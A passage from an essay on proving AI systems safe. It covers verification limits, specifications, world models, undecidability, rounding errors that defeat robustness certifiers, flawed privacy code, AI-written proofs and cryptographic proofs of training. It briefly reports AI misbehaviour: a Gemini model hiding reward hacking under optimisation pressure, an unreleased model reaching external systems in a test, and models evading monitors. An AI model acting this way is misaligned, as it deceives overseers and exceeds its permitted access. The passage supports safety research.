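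A claim about a particular network includes all its weights, which makes it far longer than most mathematical statements; even a famous conjecture usually fits on a page. Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network can crash a proof assistant, a program that checks formal mathematics. One way around this is to prove once that a verifier is correct and then run it as ordinary software. Another is to have the verifier produce a record that a simpler program can check. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such records from every tool.

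Many trained networks also lack the properties their developers want to prove, and a better prover can't change that. More than a third of the questions that α,β-CROWN settled in the main track (1,182 of 3,164) ended with a counterexample. In such cases, the only remedy is to train or design the network differently.

A single counterexample can quickly show that a property fails, but a property that holds may have no short proof. Suppose every true claim about a ReLU network had a short proof, meaning one whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Then every logical formula that cannot be satisfied would also have a short proof of that fact. This would mean that NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists expect to be false. If they are right, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness in any system of mathematics, however capable the prover.

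This doesn't mean that the networks people want to use are among them. AI systems might find structure in trained weights that human researchers have missed, which would make shorter proofs possible. They may be even more useful for designing architectures and training methods that have short proofs from the start. Theorems about such designs are much closer to ordinary mathematics because they don't have to mention any particular set of weights.

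## Can the safety of a general-purpose model be stated precisely enough to prove?

Even a perfect prover needs an exact statement to prove. For an image classifier F and a photograph x, such a statement fits on one line:

> for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.5, F(x + δ) and F(x) have the same highest-scoring category

A computer can calculate everything in this formula for any given x and δ, but nobody has a comparable formula for "the model does not deceive its user".

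Requiring every sentence the model writes to be true would prohibit honest mistakes and still allow deception. If a buyer asks whether a car has ever crashed, the reply "It passed its inspection last month" may be true and still mislead. Forbidding the model to state anything it believes to be false would instead require a formula with a term for the model's beliefs, and nobody has a reliable way to read those from the weights.

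Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the formula would need a very detailed model of the world. People also disagree about what counts as harm. The Scientist AI theorem leaves this problem open because the designers must define the harmful event H themselves.

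Developers can instead use something measurable, such as human ratings of harmfulness. But a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a system optimises for that measure. For example, optimisation pressure on a Gemini model's written reasoning reduced mentions of reward hacking but not the hacking itself.

A requirement is sometimes easier to write as a formula for a whole system than for one of its parts. No formula defines which pictures show a pedestrian, but "the car stays at least a metre away from every person" can be written as a formula about positions. Proving that a car obeys this rule requires a mathematical model that connects camera images, the car's decisions and people's movements.

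### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed Safe AI, the programme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, requires three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what the designers are unsure about.
- The specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

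Together they give a conditional guarantee:

> if world model M is correct, system A violates specification S with probability at most p

Proofs about learned controllers already have this form, with equations of motion as the world model and a safe region as the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues' examples show how much the difficulty of specifying safety varies. For a system that translates programs from one language to another, the specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain security flaws. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which is an English phrase rather than a formula.

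Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both contributed to the 2024 paper, had gone further in 2023, arguing that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). They want to start with simple hardware, such as sensors and processors with physics-based proofs that they work as specified, and combine these into larger systems with their own proofs. Early products could include chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compares this to the ban on selling drugs without them. Dalrymple and colleagues instead recommend a portfolio of methods and accept that Guaranteed Safe AI may not be the only route to a quantitative guarantee.

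### Unmodelled physics and people

Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* objects that nobody has anything like a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, a prover would rarely have accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive a strong guarantee.

For example, a developer might prove that a machine that makes DNA to order refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. To prove that the machine never makes anything dangerous, the developer would need a model of how every possible sequence affects the human body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this point, acknowledging that even a perfect theory of physics can't determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

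They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will then do so in reality with probability at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

The guarantee weakens quickly over long periods. With ε at one in 1,000, the guarantee is only 37% after 1,000 steps, and raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which poses the same problem as bounding the error of a learned model of a drone.

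To account for human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check, instead of predicting what someone will do. If the set is too narrow, real people will do things outside it, but if it includes everything a person could do, almost no advice will pass, because someone could misuse even ordinary information such as a bus timetable.

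They also reply that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans would need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This seems only partly convincing. The model might exist only inside the dangerous system's weights, where nobody could audit it. A safety proof also has to cover every plan that could work, whereas an attacker needs only one.

They also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators and outside experts can then dispute a particular assumption, though it doesn't make the assumption any more likely to be true. Similarly, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification as part of a portfolio but thinks many papers substantially overclaim.

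### Programs that no checker can classify

Another objection applies even when the specification is exact. Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, rules out a general procedure for deciding how programs behave. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains why using the example of a gatekeeper that reads programs before they run and must reject any that would ever "open the safe".

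Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle's paper appeared in November 2026. Any computation M can replace the search. The program "Run M, and open the safe if M finishes" is safe if and only if M never finishes. A gatekeeper that always gave the right verdict could therefore determine which computations finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for all computations.

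Pérez-Acle then asks what a gatekeeper can confirm if it may take as long as it likes:

| Rule | Can it eventually confirm every violation? | Can it eventually confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret you receive | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, watching it long enough will reveal that. But if one of two reports is shorter so far, an observer can't tell whether the program has stopped or is slow and may still answer.

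A time limit makes all these rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But any checker that is always correct must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs.

These results concern a checker that must classify every program correctly. They don't show that any particular program is hard to check. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were deliberately constructed and not typical. A gatekeeper may also reject programs it can't certify, including some safe ones, so it needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse.

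### Building only from a restricted class

Designers can avoid the problem by never producing arbitrary programs. For example, a ReLU network is always monotone if its architecture permits only non-negative weights, so nobody needs to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues had earlier proposed building AI from proven components. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), they also require that the system always finish its computation.

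A single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops, because it takes a fixed number of operations. Its behaviour is therefore decidable in principle, although the number of cases to check is enormous. The guarantee of stopping can disappear when a developer puts the network in a loop, as in an agent that keeps calling tools and reading the results until it signals that its task is complete. A judge function that approves each output separately may also miss harm that arises only from many outputs together.

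Melo and colleagues suggest two safeguards: a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, and an objective in which the cost of continuing grows until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is stronger because it works whatever the agent wants, while the growing cost ensures stopping only if the agent actually pursues that objective. A system that always stops may still be dangerous, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteed stopping makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned. Someone also has to write the judge function.

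Other papers draw broader conclusions from the same mathematics. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But some properties are easy to prove even for an arbitrarily complex program. If its last step clips the output to a fixed range, the output will be in that range whatever the program computed before.

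*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no algorithm can maintain a safety certificate through the changes a general AI system makes to itself. This is a serious problem if the system can rewrite itself without restriction, but less so if the designer limits the permitted changes. Gordon's property-preserving learning operations and non-negative weights are two such limits. The systems they cover are much simpler than a general AI, so it is still unknown whether a general system could be useful under such limits.

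### What the NIST proof rules out

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a proof about the security of AI systems, which it said extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI and supports a change to continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) seems to contain the same proof. It considers a chatbot with a policy that blocks certain prompts, and concludes that any policy will miss some harmful prompts.

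Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic that a program can check leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The unprovable statement is about a blocked prompt x and a large number n:

> every program that outputs x is more than n bits long

The argument has four steps:

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a blocked prompt gives a longer one. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
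2. Suppose a checker that accepts only valid proofs could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
3. This search program consists of some fixed code, including the checker, and the number n. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. If n is a million and the fixed code takes 100,000 bits, the whole program has about 100,020 bits.
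4. The program outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any blocked prompt.

The proof therefore shows that no checker can verify every truth about how long a program must be to output a blocked prompt. These truths don't concern whether the prompt is harmful or whether the policy catches it, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the argument.

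A simple counterexample shows that the broader conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a policy allows 1,000 harmless questions, word for word, and blocks everything else. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it. Yet a short program can classify every prompt correctly and let no harmful one through. Such a chatbot would have little use, but the theorem doesn't require it to be useful.

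Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has a further gap. If n is large enough, short programs can output every blocked prompt, and the statement about x is false. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify this false statement as confirming the theorem, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

Vassilev still gives developers sound practical advice, which is to keep searching for new attacks and update their rules to cover them. The best support for this advice comes from experience, including a large public competition in which prompt attacks succeeded against AI agents almost every time.

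### Proving the output instead of the model

Even if nobody can write a specification for a general-purpose model, people may still be able to write one for something the model produces. Suppose a model writes a program to sort lists, along with a proof that the program works. A small, trusted program called a proof kernel checks each step of the proof. If the kernel accepts it, the sorting program is correct even if the model is unreliable or dishonest, because the proof doesn't depend on the model's weights.

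The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved its Safeguarded AI programme in this direction. ARIA began the programme in 2024 to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers that verify what it does.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that a dedicated team had become much less valuable because general models would probably soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that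 ARIA would have chosen no team for that phase.

Ammann says the programme also changed its goal because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He also notes that a proof kernel is harder for AI systems to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

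The specification can still be wrong. If it requires only that the sorted list be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over proving, and the programme funds tools to help people write and audit them. These tools are meant to let people write specifications together with AI, but a model could leave out an important condition, and the kernel would accept the resulting proof without flagging the omission.

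A similar approach can sometimes replace a trained network. Tegmark describes an experiment, which he calls a toy example, in which software extracted a small network's method for adding numbers and rewrote it as a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Both approaches work for code and other products with exact specifications, but they offer little help with advice or persuasion, where harm and deception would still have to be defined.

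### Safety cases for training

Developers need to decide whether to continue training a model long before anyone can prove it safe. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. It was also tightening its internal controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test.

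The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety-critical industries have used such arguments for decades. OpenAI's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

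OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Other fields also needed time to develop the necessary theory. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

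A safety case can rest partly on a proof. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that training through debate makes a model safe, though many of its details are hypothetical and rely on future research. Existing theorems about debate could support the claim that honesty is a winning strategy, but the developer would need other evidence that training leads the models to adopt it.

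Safety cases also let developers combine several imperfect safeguards. If two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, and their failures are independent, only one in a million will get past both. But if half of the actions that get past one monitor also get past the other, one in 2,000 will get past both. A safety case for an AI system therefore has to justify assuming that the failures are independent, and a more capable model may learn to evade both monitors in the same way.

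## Does the proof cover the model that is actually run?

Anyone who relies on a theorem in a safety case also has to show that it applies to the software that is run. Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact real arithmetic and a training procedure that follows its mathematical description. But the deployed model rounds almost every number it computes, and the training code may contain mistakes.

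### Rounding errors

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24, so neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart. Suppose one layer adds 1,000,000 to a signal and the next subtracts it. In exact arithmetic the signal doesn't change, but in 32-bit arithmetic 0.031 becomes 0 and 0.032 becomes 0.0625. Two signals on either side of 0.03125 end up 0.0625 apart however close they were, so the program has no finite Lipschitz constant, even though the function it approximates has a constant of 1.

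Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that attackers can systematically exploit floating-point errors. They found counterexamples to a verifier's robustness claims about an ordinary trained network, and they built other networks to make a verifier give wrong answers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found perturbations of unaltered test images that changed the model's classification despite being inside the certified radius.

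Some guarantees still hold after rounding. Rounding to the nearest number never reverses the order of two numbers, so a ReLU network with non-negative weights stays monotone, provided it always adds its terms in the same order and no number overflows. Rounding can break monotonicity in functions that use division, such as the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). SoftSign always rises with x in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because the denominator rounds up.

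### Certifiers with proved code

The program that computes a certificate can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes exploitable flaws in an existing Lipschitz certifier. In a ReLU network without biases, halving every weight in the second-to-last layer and doubling every weight in the last leaves the outputs unchanged. After this rescaling was repeated enough times on an ordinary digit classifier, the certifier computed a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified. Another bug made the certifier certify any input that gave every category the same score, at any radius.

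Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check code against a specification. The program may certify an answer only if no input within the radius gets a different one. It calculates with exact fractions, so the certifier itself has no rounding errors. It also avoids power iteration, a common way to estimate Lipschitz constants, because that method approaches the true value from below and can stop too low.

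The proof still assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates for all three image classifiers used to test the Dafny program, even though Lipschitz bounds usually overstate a network's sensitivity, which leaves slack that could absorb some rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, the false certificates occurred only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, too small to matter. In float16, a 16-bit format, they occurred at radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the standard radii, a search in 32-bit arithmetic found no false certificate for any test image.

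An attacker who supplies the weights can make rounding matter at those radii too. Murray added one million to every unit in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and chose output biases that cancelled it. The certifier didn't detect the change because biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss some.

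Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds an allowance for rounding. It certifies an answer if, for every other category,

> top score − other score > K · ε + r

where K is the largest factor by which a change in the input can change the difference between the two exact scores. The term r bounds the rounding errors at the original input and at every input within ε of it. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had disproved, and it takes milliseconds per image. It lost few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements in higher precision recovered most of them.

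Murray's certifier accounts for the network's rounding. Murray checked the theory in a proof assistant called Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. The Dafny certifier's code is verified, but the certifier ignores the network's rounding.

### What LipNeXt's certificate rests on

LipNeXt, the two-billion-weight network with a built-in Lipschitz bound, trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Its weight matrices drift from orthogonality between the resets that Hu and colleagues apply once per pass through the data. The certificate depends on how close to orthogonal the stored matrices are and how accurately the finished network computes its scores, so the earlier drift doesn't affect it if training stops right after a reset.

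Small departures from orthogonality can compound. The largest model has 32 blocks with three matrix multiplications each, or 96 in total. If each multiplication could stretch a difference by 0.1%, the bound for the whole network would be 1.001⁹⁶, or about 1.10, and a claimed radius of 1 would shrink to 0.91. At 0.4%, about the largest relative error from rounding one number to bfloat16, the radius would shrink to 0.68.

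A developer can correct for this by computing an upper bound on how much each stored matrix can stretch a vector, then dividing the radius by the product of those bounds. The resulting certificate applies only to those weights.

The proof needs a separate allowance for rounding while the network runs, like Murray's r. Murray's theory allows the absolute-value activation that LipNeXt uses, but it covers only networks built from plain matrix layers and functions that act on one number at a time. It therefore doesn't cover LipNeXt's last step before classification, which takes the square root of a sum of squares over all positions in the image. The number format used for certification also matters, because bfloat16 is eight times coarser than float16.

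### Errors in private training code

Differential privacy depends on the training code clipping each gradient and adding the right amount of noise. An auditor can test a claimed ε by attacking the result. The auditor trains many models with a certain record and many without it, then guesses from each model whether the record was present. Suppose the guess is "present" for a share a of the models trained with the record and a share b of the others. The definition requires a ≤ e^ε · b + δ, so

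> ε ≥ ln((a − δ)/b)

If a is 20%, b is 2% and δ is negligible, then ε is at least 2.3, before allowing for sampling error. An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't confirm one, because a better attack might reveal more leakage.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited an open-source implementation of private training whose developers claimed ε = 0.21. They found that ε was at least 2.79, with about a one in ten billion chance of error. A single record could therefore change the probability of some outcomes by a factor of about 16, instead of the promised 1.23.

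A more widespread problem was how developers picked batches. The usual proof assumes that each record joins each batch at random, independently of the other records and batches. Many implementations instead shuffled the data and went through it in order, but reported the ε for random sampling. If random sampling uses each record once per pass on average, a record has about a 37% chance of being left out of a given pass. Shuffling includes every record in every pass, so the model can reveal more about each one. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that the true privacy loss can be substantially higher than the reported one.

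Random sampling produces batches of varying size, but AI hardware works best with fixed sizes. Later software fills small batches with blank entries, drops records from batches that are too large, and corrects the privacy calculation accordingly. Google used this method for VaultGemma. With an average batch of 518,000 sequences, the size typically varies by only about 720, so a capacity 1% above the average would almost never overflow. New training runs can therefore use random sampling, but an ε published for an older model that used shuffling may still be too low.

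### Checking the program itself

Verifying the code directly is one way to close the gap between theorem and code. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, including activation functions, single layers and complete networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

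These tools also have to depend on models of the computer's memory and of its mathematical library, which computes functions such as tanh. Supplying explicit code for those functions helped little. The benchmark has been part of the main software verification competition since the 2026 edition, which may lead to better tools. Most of the tools improved greatly after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared.

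Developers normally write a network in PyTorch, export it to an exchange format and give that file to a verifier. Each conversion can change a detail, such as how the network pads the edge of an image, and the verifier then proves something about a slightly different network. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the network inside the proof assistant Lean.

TorchLean represents the network as a single graph of operations. The same graph can use real numbers in a proof, 32-bit numbers in training, or intervals in verification. George and colleagues proved that TorchLean's gradient calculation gives the true derivative for the operations it supports. Outside verifiers can produce certificates, which Lean then checks against the graph.

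TorchLean can speed up calculations by passing them to unverified code on graphics processors. George and colleagues label these calls as boundaries of the proof. A theorem about the graph then applies to the actual run only if that code computes what the graph specifies.

### Proofs written by AI

Verifying ordinary software used to take experts years of work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and went as follows:

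1. The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and watch for crashes.
2. They restated each test as a property of the compiled program: for every input under 64 MB, it exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the property.
4. Rocq's proof kernel checked it.

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries and run to 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 per instruction. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

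The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a fairly simple processor design. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different version of the standard C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) extends the approach to the more common x86 processors and C library. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 316 instructions in that setting, compared with 14 in the simpler one. Leip's proof assumes the exact processor in the machine the team used to develop it.

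Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove more demanding properties about the security of the encryption software behind the messaging app Signal, such as the secrecy of the initial key exchange. The proof is 6.5 million lines long and depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the properties and describe the processor. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

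A proof like Anthropic's would have some direct value for training software. If it covered a library that reads training data, a malformed file could not corrupt the program's memory through that library. But the proof would not have caught the privacy bug that Tramèr and colleagues found, because a program can fail to add noise and still run without crashing.

To rule out that bug, the specification would have to say that each update is a sum of clipped gradients plus noise of the stated size. This is much easier to write than a definition of deception, and the proofs for Signal suggest that AI could prove properties about as difficult. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) share Ammann's view that the bottleneck is moving to specifications, models and assumptions. Training code would need a hardware model that is harder to build than the RISC-V one, because the code runs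 on thousands of graphics processors in parallel, and the order in which they add numbers can change the rounding.

### Proving which program ran

A proof that training software is correct doesn't show that the developer used it. Cryptographic proofs of training address this without revealing the data or the weights. The developer publishes commitments, which are short codes that bind the developer to specific data and starting weights. The developer then turns every arithmetic operation of the run into an equation and proves that hidden values consistent with the commitments satisfy all the equations.

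The verifier doesn't have to repeat the training, because many such systems combine the equations into a claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a billion and the verifier picks one of 10⁷⁶ possible points at random, a false claim has at most a one in 10⁶⁷ chance of passing. The equations use whole numbers, so the developer has to train with a whole-number approximation of ordinary arithmetic, and the proof covers that version.

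Producing the proof takes much more work than checking it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on an image classifier with ten million weights. Each training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes to prove, so one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about a month. The final proof was 1.63 MB and took 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasted. An earlier system, *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), needed less than a second per step for a network of similar size with batches of 64. VaultGemma has a hundred times as many weights as these networks, and its batches were thousands of times larger.

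In *Confidential-DPproof*, Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to differential privacy. The auditor helps generate the random numbers, so the developer can't choose convenient noise. They took about 100 hours to train a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91% accuracy and prove that the run satisfied ε = 0.55.

Such a proof shows that the developer followed the stated procedure on the committed data. But the data could still contain a planted backdoor, and the procedure could still produce an unsafe model. The developer could also secretly train a second model and serve it to users, unless someone checks that the model being served matches the commitment.
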